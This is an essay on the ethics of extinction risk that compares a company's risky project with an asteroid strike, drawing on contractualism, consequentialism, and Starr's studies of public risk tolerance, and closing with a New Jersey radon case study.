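Another objection, which Suikkanen raises in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, is that the ex ante view gives odd importance to knowing who will die. If a factory knows that its fumes will kill Ann, she can object to certain death. If it knows only that they will kill one of a million people, each person can object only to a one-in-a-million risk of death. The factory could apparently make the fumes permissible by destroying its record of who will die. With an extinction risk, there is no particular victim to identify,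 because either everyone dies or no one does.

### Two projects with the same expected deaths

A project that gives each of the world's eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death could, like the chemical plant, impose risks that are independent or linked. A scattered project, which leaks a chemical that kills at random, will almost certainly kill between 7,600 and 8,400 people. An all-or-nothing project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and otherwise harms nobody. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases.

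Suppose that everyone would otherwise live another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours. A one-in-a-million chance of losing those years shortens each person's expected life by 0.35 hours, or 21 minutes. Suppose also that each project spares everyone an hour of drudgery, and that avoiding an hour of drudgery is worth an hour of life. Stopping either project would then deprive each person of a benefit worth an hour of life, and a complaint against the project has to outweigh that loss.

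| How we weigh the complaint | Scattered project | All-or-nothing project |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante: each person's loss times her own chance of it | 21 minutes, so permissible | 21 minutes, so permissible |
| Ex post: the full loss, however unlikely | 40 years, so wrong | 40 years, so wrong |
| A compromise: the full loss times the chance that anyone suffers it | 40 years, so wrong | 21 minutes, so permissible |

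The ex ante view permits the scattered project, even though it will kill thousands of people to save the rest an hour each. Weighing full losses forbids both projects, along with anything else that could conceivably kill someone. The compromise does distinguish between the projects, but it makes the one that might end humanity easier to justify.

That leniency follows from the aim of ex post contractualists, which is to protect losers from winners. In the scattered case, about 8,000 people die while everyone else keeps the hour, and the dead can complain that others profited at their expense. In the all-or-nothing case, the harms are perfectly correlated, so either everyone gains an hour or everyone dies, and nobody profits from another person's death. If the benefits are equally shared, the only remaining dispute is whether improbability should weaken a complaint. But contractualism cannot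 account for the most alarming thing about the project, which is that everyone might die at once. Each person's complaint is about what the project may do to her, and pairwise comparison gives eight billion such complaints no more weight than one.

Unequal benefits make this worse. Suppose the all-or-nothing project spares nobody any drudgery, but its profits are worth a week of life to the company's owner. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes the ex ante view as permitting whatever satisfies the strongest individual claim, where the strength of a claim depends on the person's expected value beforehand. The owner's claim is then worth a week and nobody else's is worth more than 21 minutes, so he may go ahead. The complaints against him total 320,000 years of life, but the ex ante view doesn't allow adding them together. Fried worried that the ex ante view ends up agreeing with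 aggregation, except in some cases where the good and bad chances fall unevenly. They do here, and the ex ante view permits a gamble that aggregation would forbid.

A contractualist can reply that we should judge principles rather than single acts. If a thousand owners relied on the same principle, the chance that everyone dies would be about one in 1,000. Each person's complaint would grow to about 15 days of expected life and outweigh the owner's week. This reply works well for common activities such as driving, but much less well for a technology that only five companies can build, since five such risks would shorten each person's expected life by less than two hours. The ex ante view is therefore a poor basis for objecting to a company that endangers humanity, at least without something like a right against risk. Rüger thinks the view has other implications that contractualists would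 find very hard to accept, and that they should therefore adopt an ex post approach.

Suikkanen tries to combine the two approaches by counting both the harms that actually occur and the risks that people live under. Everyone would then have some complaint against the all-or-nothing project even if, as is overwhelmingly likely, it harms nobody. People also live under the asteroid's risk, but they can complain about it only if someone could have reduced it.

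A different proposal, in Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is to discount complaints for objective risk but not for ignorance. A die that nobody has rolled yet has a real chance of landing on six, whereas a card lying face down is already either an ace or not, and the odds express only our ignorance. A one-in-a-million estimate for an asteroid strike this century mostly reflects ignorance, because the asteroid's orbit is more or less settled. The company's estimate may also reflect ignorance. If its design has a fatal flaw that nobody has noticed, the danger is already there, and the company can't weaken anyone's complaint by quoting the odds. This seems right for judging the company afterwards, but it gives less guidance beforehand, when nobody can tell whether the complaint is worth 40 years or nothing.

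### Is extinction worse when people cause it?

Contractualism is a theory of which acts are wrong, and an outcome can be terrible without anyone having acted wrongly. So extinction could be equally bad whether the company or the asteroid causes it, even if only the first case involves wrongdoing.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject anything, and the end of civilisation gives someone a complaint only if it affects them. On this view, if everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered from it against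 their will, the resulting extinction would wrong no one.

On this view, an asteroid and a reckless project can be bad in the same ways, since both can cause pain, early death and dread. But the project's directors also wrong the people they endanger, because they act on a principle that those people could reject. This is the same kind of wrong as recklessly killing the inhabitants of one village, though it has far more victims.

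Philosophers disagree about whether unborn people have a complaint. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) say that nothing in contractualism itself excludes them. They borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. A possible person might then have a claim to exist, though not the same sort of claim as a living person's claim to a benefit. If so, the directors wrong possible people as well as actual ones, and so do officials who ignore an asteroid they could have deflected. This matters most for voluntary extinction, where no living person objects. It adds little to the case against the project, because if complaints can't be combined, trillions of extra complainants don't make any one person's complaint stronger.

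People who lived in the past may also have claims on us. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong our forebears who gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would also make those sacrifices less worthwhile, but nobody would be to blame unless someone had allowed it to hit.

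### The manner of dying out and the loss that follows

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad. On a graph of a catastrophe's badness against the number of deaths, the line rises until everyone has died and then goes flat. On a *further-loss view*, there is an additional loss at that point, because humanity's absence is also bad or deprives the world of something good. Torres counts Scanlon's contractualism as an equivalence view and, with some qualifications, holds an equivalence view too.

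According to an equivalence view, an asteroid and a human project that kill everyone in the same way are equally bad, but they might kill in different ways. Torres suggests that extinction could cause suffering that other disasters don't, since people who know that everything is ending can't comfort one another with the thought that life will go on. People might have thirty years to despair if astronomers saw an asteroid coming, while a runaway machine might kill everyone before anyone noticed. But people who learn that a company gambled with their lives may feel betrayed as well as afraid. An equivalence theorist could judge either extinction worse because of how people die and what they know, but not merely because people caused it.

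Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that if humanity survives, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and too soon. Extinction seems to differ in that it leaves no survivors. He describes two common explanations of why that matters, beyond the suffering and the deaths. One appeals to all the flourishing lives that would never happen. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people if humanity lasts another ten million years at a constant population. Parfit drew on the same kind of loss when he compared the death of 99% of humanity with the death of everyone. The other explanation is that humanity itself is worth conserving.

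*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) contrasts these explanations and develops the idea that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, not for what it produces. On that account, trying to sustain humanity is a fitting response to its value, whether or not a larger population is always better. This reason is compatible with contractualism, because Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to one another. The company's directors could wrong each person they endanger and also fail to respond properly to the value of humanity.

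On either explanation, the loss is the same whether an asteroid or a human project caused it. A flood and a careless curator can destroy the same painting. Only the curator has failed to treat the painting as its value requires, but that failure doesn't make the loss any greater.

One exception concerns artificial intelligence. Torres notes that Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill extend "human" to non-biological descendants with comparable moral status. Under such definitions, a machine that killed and replaced us might count as continuing humanity, so someone concerned mainly with the long future could think the asteroid would be worse. That judgment depends on whether the machine would have experiences or anything else worth valuing. Even if it did, its survival would not answer the complaints of the eight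 billion people it killed.

Even people who think the world would be better without us mostly condemn the project. Torres calls them pro-extinctionists. One of them, David Benatar, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children, and rejects killing as a means. Most pro-extinctionists think the asteroid and the project would both bring a terrible end followed by an improvement, but that only the project would involve wrongdoing.

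Suppose a government can afford to remove only one of two equally likely extinction risks, the asteroid's or the company's. If everyone would die in the same way and leave no successors, none of these views implies that one outcome is worse than the other. If removing either risk would cost the same, citizens also have no stronger complaint against the government for neglecting one than for neglecting the other. But the government may not need to spend much to remove the company's risk, because the company can remove it by stopping the activity that creates it.

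## The consequentialist case against any difference

A consequentialist judges acts only by their outcomes. On this view, the company's ability to stop matters only because it may make its risk easier to remove than the asteroid's, and the government has no further moral difference to consider.

1. We should judge acts and policies by their outcomes, multiplying the value of an uncertain outcome by its probability.
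2. Human extinction is the same outcome whether an asteroid or a company causes it.
3. So if an asteroid and a company have the same chance of killing everyone, they threaten the same loss.
4. So we have equally strong reasons to reduce either risk.

Step 2 assumes that people would die in the same way and leave no successors. Step 1 is more controversial. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism. But someone can reject consequentialism as a guide to personal conduct and still want a government to spend its money where it will save the most lives.

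### Killing, letting die and the shallow pond

A consequentialist has to deny that causing a death is in itself worse than failing to prevent one. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, argued for this view by comparing a man who drowns a child in the bath with a man who watches one drown. Both men have the same motive and aim, and the man who watches is ready to push the child's head back under. Any moral difference between them would therefore have to come from the difference between killing and letting die. If that difference mattered in itself, the man who watches could say in his defence that he only let the child die, but Rachels thought this was no defence.

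He also had an explanation for why people believe otherwise. Most of the killings we hear about are murders, while most cases of letting die involve doctors with humane motives. We learn to think worse of killing, although the motives account for the difference. We may make a similar mistake about hazards, since a greedy owner appears more often in stories of industrial disasters than in stories of earthquakes. A fair comparison requires an official as bad as the owner. Suppose an official could deflect an asteroid heading for a city, but leaves it alone because the city votes for the other party. Few of us would judge him less harshly because he didn't cause the danger.

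Rachels's argument works for this pair of cases but may not generalise. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan, who agreed with Rachels's conclusion, criticised this form of argument in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988). Morally relevant features can interact, so a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases can still matter in another, just as a light switch that does nothing during a power cut works at other times.

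Kagan's attack on the distinction in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) starts from a premise his opponents usually accept, that we have some reason to help other people. Dougherty explains in *Agent-neutral deontology* (2011) that Kagan takes this to be a reason to promote the good. A ban on killing then looks like an exception that its defenders have to justify. Dougherty replies that opponents can deny that the reason to help is a reason to promote the good. Thomson, for example, denied that there is such a thing as goodness pure and simple. Someone who holds this view can base the duty to help on the virtue of benevolence instead, and then the ban on killing isn't an exception that needs justifying.

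Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) argues that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, if you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you'll ruin your clothes. It makes no difference whether the child slipped or somebody threw her in. By the same principle, we ought to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth if we can do so cheaply.

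*The nature and limits of the duty of rescue* disputes this use of the pond example, arguing that the duty to rescue arises from the direct physical encounter between the rescuer and the person in danger. A taxpayer who could help fund a telescope has no such encounter. He may have other reasons to pay, but the pond example alone wouldn't establish them.

Treating doing and allowing alike makes morality both more permissive and more demanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if doing harm is no worse than allowing it, we should have no objection to bombing innocent civilians when that would reduce the total number of deaths in a war. There should also be an outcry over the millions of children whom richer countries allow to die of malnutrition and measles.

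### Parfit's two wars

The consequentialist case for giving extinction special attention comes largely from the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, as described in The New York Review of Books' review of Ord's *The Precipice*. He guessed that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". With today's population, a war that kills 99% would kill 7.92 billion people. Killing the last 1% would add 80 million deaths and prevent the existence of everyone who might have been born later.

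Parfit's example compares wars, but his argument would work just as well with asteroids of two sizes. Bostrom and Ord later defined existential risk without reference to its cause. According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom's definition covers anything that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or ruin its prospects for good, and Ord's covers any threat to humanity's long-term potential. Ord sorts risks into natural and human-made ones, but a consequentialist needs that distinction only to estimate how likely each risk is.

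How much is at stake depends on whether future people count. Cremer and Kemp report Matheney's low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, which assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average. If only living people count, as on a person-affecting view, the same reduction would save 8,000. Both figures apply equally to the asteroid and the company, so a consequentialist can defend equal concern without settling that question.

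The reviewer complains that this way of thinking could make us slaves to the future. Suppose that each century of civilisation has a value V, and that the risk of extinction is always r per century. Humanity can then expect to last 1/r centuries, so the future is worth V/r. At Ord's overall figure of one in six, that is 6V. Permanently halving the risk raises it to 12V, and halving it again raises it to 24V. The second halving is worth twice as much as the first, so the more we sacrifice for safety, the more we ought to sacrifice. This is a serious objection to how much a consequentialist may ask of the present generation, but it is no reason to treat risks from asteroids and from companies differently.

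### Where the next pound should go

Suppose a government has £1 billion to spend on reducing extinction risk this century, and faces two threats. All the figures are invented. Asteroids have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, and £200 million spent on telescopes and a deflection system would remove 90% of that risk. Laboratories that work on dangerous viruses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, but they are so hard to police that £1 billion of inspections would remove only 1% of that risk.

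| | Asteroids | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction this century | 10 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| Cost of the programme | £200 million | £1 billion |
| Reduction in risk | 9 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Reduction per £100 million | 4.5 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Cost per expected life saved, counting only people now alive | £2,800 | £12,500 |

The laboratories are a hundred times as dangerous as the asteroids, but a pound spent on telescopes removes four and a half times as much risk as a pound spent on inspections. So the government should pay for the telescopes first and spend the other £800 million on inspections. If every pound spent on inspections is equally effective, this lowers the risk of extinction by 17 in a million, compared with 10 in a million if all the money goes to the laboratories. It saves 136,000 lives on average instead of 80,000,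 counting only people now alive. Any further money should also go to inspections, because the remaining asteroid risk is only one in a million.

Human-made risks are often cheaper to reduce than natural ones. Suppose a single laboratory accounts for 10 in a million of the risk, and the government could close it for £5 million in legal costs. A consequentialist also has to count the value of what the laboratory would have produced. If its research is worth £95 million, closing it costs society £100 million and removes more than twice as much risk per pound as the telescopes. Closing it would be a worse use of resources than inspections if the research were worth £10 billion. Whether the owner had any right to put people in danger doesn't affect this calculation.

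### Differences that a consequentialist can accept

In practice, a consequentialist may still worry far more about companies than about asteroids, because the two kinds of risk differ in ways that affect outcomes, most obviously in size. The New York Review of Books gives Ord's estimates of the risk over the coming century as one in ten for artificial intelligence, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in 10,000 for all natural causes combined. If the total risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity could expect to last 600 years. Permanently removing every natural risk would add about four months to that, while removing the risk from artificial intelligence would add about 900 years.

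Human-made risks can also grow faster. A natural risk of one in a million per decade adds up to about 10 in a million over a century. If a human-made risk starts at the same level and doubles every decade, it adds up to about 1,000 in a million. A government that compares only this decade's figures will badly underestimate the human-made risk.

Another difference is that companies learn from one another and respond to incentives, and natural hazards don't. A company that gambles and gets away with it may gamble again, and its competitors may copy it. Permission for one project also sets a precedent that makes it harder to refuse the next, so a consequentialist has to count the later risks when judging the first project. Fines and prosecutions can discourage companies from taking risks, and a law that changes the behaviour of a whole industry may cost very little. But companies also respond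 to penalties by hiding their accidents or moving abroad.

These facts don't all count against human projects. A dangerous technology might cure diseases or protect us from some other catastrophe, and a consequentialist must count those benefits, as Bostrom does in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. Natural risks also aren't always small or hard to control. If officials could prevent a natural disaster cheaply, a consequentialist will judge their neglect as severely as a company's recklessness with the same expected harm.

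### When the sums favour the company

Suppose a company's project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone but will certainly produce a drug that saves 10,000 lives. If we count only people now alive, the project would kill 8,000 people on average and save 10,000. If nothing else is at stake, a consequentialist must approve of it, even if everybody outside the company objects. Their objections matter only if ignoring them would have further effects, such as fear or unrest.

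If future people count, the drug no longer justifies the risk, but other horrors become permissible. On Matheney's estimate, a government should be willing to kill a million unwilling people in an experiment if this would make extinction one in a million less likely, because the experiment would save ten billion lives on average. Cremer and Kemp worry that people will use the study of catastrophes to justify such dangerous "exceptional actions". The danger extends beyond strict consequentialists. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen discusses Greaves and MacAskill's suggestion that people can appeal to how much is at stake to argue from what is best for the far future to what we ought to do.

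*Rule consequentialists* reply that we should use outcomes to choose rules and then judge acts by those rules. In the version the philosopher Brad Hooker defended in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A rule that lets companies endanger the public whenever they calculate that the benefits outweigh the harms would probably have terrible results, because companies have an interest in underestimating the danger and each would decide without considering what the others were doing. A rule that requires public permission would be safer.

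This is a good reason to distrust the company's arithmetic, but it offers less protection when the stakes are highest. Hooker included a rule requiring people to break other rules when that is necessary to prevent a disaster, and a company that claims its project will save humanity from something worse could appeal to it. Rule consequentialism also explains the wrong in a roundabout way. On this view, the company broke a rule with good average effects, but the people it endangers would presumably object that it had no right to gamble with their lives.

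In "Rights and Agency" (1982), the economist Amartya Sen instead proposed counting the violation of rights among the bad features of an outcome, alongside suffering and death. This gives rights weight without making them absolute. In his example, Donna can save a shopkeeper from a racist beating only by breaking into another man's room to find out where the shopkeeper has gone. Breaking in violates a right, but it prevents a much worse violation, so she should do it.

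If we count a death that violates someone's rights as ten ordinary deaths, the company's project has an expected harm equivalent to 80,000 deaths, so saving 10,000 people doesn't justify it. But a consequentialist who counts rights violations as bad outcomes has to give up step 2 of the argument for equal concern, because extinction caused by the company is then a worse outcome than extinction caused by the asteroid. The government's budget would also change, with all the money going to the laboratories, because a weight of ten would make £100 million of inspections worth more than twice as much as £100 million of telescopes.

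Even giving killing a very large weight doesn't protect people in every case. Dougherty imagines that the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. If we try to minimise killings, you should kill the third, because two killings are worse than one however bad each is. Similarly, a company could defend its gamble with everyone's lives by showing that it would stop two competitors from taking equally dangerous ones.

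### Reasons that belong to one agent

Most opponents of consequentialism think you should refuse the mafia's demand, and they usually explain this by appealing to *agent-relative* reasons. An agent-relative reason gives each person an aim that refers to herself, such as not killing anyone herself, whereas an *agent-neutral* reason gives everybody the same aim, such as reducing the number of killings. On this view, your agent-relative reason not to kill permits you to refuse to kill the third stranger, even though two others will die.

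On one compromise view about extinction, a company's directors have a special reason not to endanger people, because they would be the ones doing it. A foundation deciding which of two risks to reduce has only the general reason to save lives, which applies equally to the risk from an asteroid. It may therefore be wrong for the directors to impose a risk of extinction, even though the foundation should not give reducing that risk priority over reducing the other.

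Dougherty doubts that the special reason is about the agent. If your only objection to killing the third stranger is that you would be the killer, you seem to care too much about your own innocence. He suggests that everyone, including a bystander, could share the aim that nobody should kill in order to prevent more killings. The philosopher Kieran Setiya has a similar view. *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) reports his argument that when you shouldn't harm one person to benefit others, you generally shouldn't want anyone else to do so either. *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021) objects that his account fails to capture some features of the constraints it is meant to explain.

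Even if Dougherty and Setiya are right that the foundation should oppose the company's gamble as firmly as the directors should, it doesn't follow that the foundation should put the company ahead of the asteroid. Dougherty's shared aim is about sacrificing one person to save others. A bystander could hope that you refuse the mafia's demand and still think it just as important to save someone from a rockfall as from a murderer.

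### Preventing wrongs and preventing accidents

In *Killing and Rescuing*, Oberman (2020) imagines that an attacker is about to kill a victim, and you can save her only by killing the attacker. Elsewhere, a hiker will die of a snakebite unless you drive her to hospital immediately. You can't save both. Oberman argues that killing the attacker is unnecessary, because you can save a life without killing anyone. He allows that a wrongful death may be additionally bad, since it might damage the victim's honour or make the attacker's own life worse, but he doesn't think this is important enough to justify killing.

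Only one of the options in his example involves killing someone, so it leaves open what to do when both rescues are harmless. Suppose two swimmers are drowning. A wave swept one of them off the rocks, and a man pushed the other and ran away. A lifeguard who can reach only one of them has no obvious reason to choose the one who was pushed, because saving him won't undo the man's wrong. If she could instead stop the man before he pushed anyone, she would prevent a wrong as well as a death. A government that stops a company before its project starts is in the same position, which leaves the question of whether preventing the wrong gives it any reason to act beyond preventing the deaths.

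Mogensen (2015), in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?*, asks whether a bystander may let somebody else commit an *optimific* wrong, an act that is wrong although it has the best outcome. An example is pushing a hiker in front of a runaway trolley to save a larger number of people. He cites a large web survey in which only 11% of participants thought it permissible to push someone onto the tracks in a case like this. There is a plausible argument that the bystander may allow the push, because allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it and the result would be better. To resist this argument, we would need some reason to prevent any wrong act beyond the reasons to protect its victim. Mogensen argues that it would be a mistake to value the prevention of wrongs in this way.

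*Preventing optimific wrongings* (2016) replies that in certain key cases the bystander may not stand aside just because the outcome will be better. This would make it harder for a government to justify tolerating the company's project by its benefits. But it doesn't show that people in danger from a company should have priority over people in equal danger from an asteroid. The article also accepts that we don't generally do wrong by failing to prevent wrongs that lead to better outcomes.

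Anyone who gives priority to preventing wrongs should say how much priority it deserves. In the budget example, a government that put the laboratories first would spend nothing on asteroids and save 56,000 fewer lives on average. It would be hard to explain to those people that their deaths mattered less because nobody was to blame for the asteroid. Priority is much more plausible as a way to break ties, when a pound would reduce either risk by the same amount.

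A government may also have reasons that an ordinary bystander lacks. It decides which laboratories may operate, and many people think its first duty is to protect citizens from one another. If it licensed or funded the laboratory, it helped create the danger, and it can't defend neglecting that danger by saying that it was saving people from something else.

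## What people tolerate in practice

Philosophers haven't settled whether a risk imposed by a company needs more justification than the risk from an asteroid, but people accept some dangers and refuse others every day. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to infer a public standard of acceptable risk from American accident statistics. "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", his paper in *Science*, concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. The figure became famous, although it rested on very few data points.

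### Starr's method

Starr applied the idea of revealed preference to a whole society. He assumed that accident records show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind them are stable enough to predict what people will accept. He measured risk in deaths per person-hour of exposure. If a million people each ski for 50 hours and 50 of them die, skiing kills one person per million hours. He plotted this rate against the yearly benefit per person in dollars. He took the benefit of a voluntary activity, such as hunting, to be what participants spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one to be what it added to people's incomes.

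Starr used the death rates from disease and natural disasters as reference levels. Disease killed about one person per million person-hours, or a little under 1% of the population each year. Floods, lightning and other natural hazards killed roughly one person in a million each year, or one per nine billion person-hours. Starr suggested that people use the risk of disease as a yardstick for other risks. As more Americans drove, the death rate on the roads fell until it levelled off just below the rate for disease, and he thought this probably reflected a real social judgment about acceptable risk.

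He also claimed that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the third power of the benefit:

R = kB³,

where R is the risk, B is the benefit and k is a constant. Doubling the benefit would make people accept eight times the risk. On a graph with logarithmic scales this relation is a straight line. Starr drew one line for voluntary activities and a parallel one for involuntary activities about three orders of magnitude lower, which is where the factor of 1,000 comes from.

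The factor of 1,000 doesn't show how people compare the asteroid with the company, because Starr's involuntary group mixed natural hazards with motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. His measure also doesn't distinguish between people dying separately and dying together, so by that measure a project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone within a year would be no worse than floods and lightning.

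### How the lines moved

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data. They began with miners' wages, which had been one source of the third-power relation. A miner would earn most of his wage even if the mine were perfectly safe, so they subtracted $2 an hour, the approximate rate for basic work in coal mining in 1967, and treated the rest as payment for danger. Risk then rose roughly in proportion to that payment.

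An invented example shows why this matters. One miner earns $2.50 an hour, and another earns $4.00 and faces four times the risk. The second wage is 1.6 times the first, and 1.6 cubed is about 4, which fits Starr's relation. But if $2 of each wage is pay for the work itself, the payments for danger are $0.50 and $2.00, and the same figures also fit a relation in which risk is directly proportional to payment.

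The new figure is also uncertain. Otway and Cohen cite guides to setting industrial wages in which danger accounts for at most 10% of pay, yet their subtraction treats half of a $4 wage as payment for danger. They also note that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones but had fewer accidents, so something other than danger was affecting wages. When Connolly and Mazur added further mining industries and American states, they did not think the data justified any relation between risk and pay.

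For the wider set of activities, Otway and Cohen used a computer to find the best-fitting lines. They left out natural hazards because Starr had assigned them no benefit and therefore placed them arbitrarily along the benefit axis.

| Data | Starr's relation | Otway and Cohen's fit | Effect of doubling the benefit, on their fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' pay | Third power of the whole wage | Roughly proportional to danger pay | Risk doubles |
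| Voluntary activities | Third power | Power of 1.8 | Risk rises about 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | Third power | About the sixth power | Risk rises about 64 times |

The new lines aren't parallel, so there is no longer a single ratio between the risks people accept voluntarily and involuntarily. With these exponents, the ratio changes as

B^1.8 / B^6 = B^(−4.2).

Each time the benefit doubles, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk shrinks by a factor of about 18. If voluntary risks were 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones at one level of benefit, the two would be equal once the benefit was about five times as large. Otway and Cohen thought that choice and personal control affect what people accept, but they considered any numerical ratio drawn from these data speculative.

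Otway and Cohen also did not believe the sixth-power result, because only three points remained in the involuntary group and moving any one of them could change the line dramatically. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that using the value of the industry's output instead would give only about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the third power of benefit, this tenfold change alone alters the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as much as the gap between Starr's lines.

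Starr's use of disease as a yardstick was no better supported. Disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, so people may have bought cars because they could now afford them, whatever they thought of the death rate. Psychologists later asked people Starr's questions directly in surveys, which at least avoids guessing their reasons from national accident records.

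### Putting up with a risk

Even flawless accident statistics would show only which risks people put up with. Otway and Cohen point out that such records show how great a danger was but not what people believed about it at the time. Americans lived with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, long before officials recognised it as a serious household problem in 1984. Someone applying Starr's method in 1980 could have concluded that Americans found the lung cancers it caused acceptable.

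People may also know about a risk but be unable to do anything about it. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg made this objection in a newspaper column in January 1970. He could make the electricity in his own house safer by paying for better wiring, and he thought this market was reasonably fair. But he could not pay to avoid the danger of a nuclear accident, and he wasn't sure where he could emigrate to escape it. He wanted the burden of risk to fall on the sponsors of untried technologies, who stood to profit from them, rather than on a "helpless consumer public".

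Lederberg thought Starr was using the death rate from conventional electricity, four a year for each large power station, as a standard for nuclear plants. By that standard, a nuclear accident that caused ten fatal cancers would be acceptable once every two and a half years. Starr replied in a letter (1970) that Lederberg had misread him. He said he had meant to show that protecting the owners' investment may require more safety than the public requires. He had tried to describe the balance society had struck, without advocating it, and had stressed that the analysis was "approximate and exploratory".

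That answers the charge that Starr was promoting nuclear power, but it also limits how others can use his figures. What a society has tolerated is a guide to what it may rightly impose only if trial and error produces a fair balance of risks and benefits. This is doubtful when the people who make the decisions don't bear the risk, and it is false for extinction, because nobody would survive to correct the error. People's failure to stop a dangerous project also doesn't show that they accept it, since most of the world's eight billion people may never have heard of it and the rest may have no way to stop it.

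### Radon from rock and radon from a factory

Most of the radon that New Jersey residents were exposed to in the 1980s came from natural uranium in rock and soil, but some came from soil contaminated with radium from a factory that had made luminous paint. Because the gas is the same in both cases, New Jersey allows a better comparison of natural and human-made risks than Starr's mixture of aeroplanes, cigarettes and power stations.

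Natural radon was a serious danger. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that indoor radon caused 5,000 to 20,000 fatal lung cancers a year nationwide, and about 30% of houses in northern New Jersey exceeded its guideline for action. State officials worried that publicity would cause panic, but Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz (1987), in *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon*, found that the most common response was apathy. Their data included a statewide survey of 800 residents. *Optimistic biases in public perceptions of the risk from radon* reports a separate survey of 657 homeowners, in which people who hadn't tested their homes tended to think they were at less risk than their neighbours.

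Even homeowners who knew they had high radon levels reported little anger. *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989) describes a survey of 141 people who had found levels above the guideline and had asked the state to check them. They rated six emotions on a scale from 1 to 5. Concern averaged 3.6, fear 2.2 and anger 1.8, the lowest of the six. Their overall distress was almost uncorrelated with the radon level in their house (0.10 for the basement reading and 0.02 for the first floor). These people were not typical, since only 141 of the 359 the state invited completed the questionnaire. They were probably more worried about radon than most residents, which makes their lack of anger more striking.

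The factory waste caused a different reaction. In 1986 the state needed somewhere to put 10,000 cubic yards of contaminated soil from around people's homes. *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy* (Russell, 1988) describes how officials planned to mix it with clean soil and dump it in an abandoned quarry near the rural town of Vernon. State experts thought the danger insignificant, but residents threatened civil disobedience. People in nearby Warwick, New York, formed a group called Warwick Against the Radon Dump and campaigned in both states (Gavan, 2016, *Warwick Against the Radon Dump successful campaign was 30 years ago*). The New Jersey Assembly Environmental Quality Committee held a hearing in Vernon on five bills about how to handle such soil (*Public Hearing*, 1986). The opponents won, and the clean-up of the contaminated neighbourhoods around Montclair and Glen Ridge lasted until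 December 2004, according to the EPA.

Peter Sandman, who led the radon research at Rutgers University, told Russell that natural radon "has no villain. It's God's radon." Vernon had an obvious villain, a government that seemed to be imposing a risk without asking permission. Sandman set out the wider theory in the *EPA Journal*, alongside an essay by the economist Milton Russell (1987). He called the expected number of deaths the *hazard* and everything else that upsets people about a risk the *outrage*, and defined risk as the sum of the two. The sources of outrage include coercion, unfairness and officials who don't listen. Sandman thought people were right to count these as part of risk, so he didn't think the residents of Vernon were simply miscalculating.

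His explanation is plausible, but the New Jersey cases differ in too many ways to confirm it. A family worried about natural radon had to test its house and perhaps pay for repairs, while a resident of Vernon could demand that the state take its soil elsewhere. The natural radon was already in people's homes, but the soil would have brought a new danger to the town. Another problem is that the comparison is between the average resident of a state and the people who protested in one small area. To see whether blame made the difference, we would need two towns that faced the same new danger and the same cost of avoiding it, where only one had someone to blame. Controlled experiments on blame come closer to this.

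The apathy also doesn't show that people had weighed the natural risk and accepted it. After the state of Maine sent pamphlets to people who had tested their homes, those with low radon levels were as likely to take action as those with high levels. Ann Fisher of the EPA reported this in the same issue of the journal and noted that some people were therefore paying to reduce tiny risks while others ignored large ones. Milton Russell argued that the public has the right to choose more risk than experts would like, as long as it does so knowingly, but many New Jersey householders hadn't made a knowing choice.

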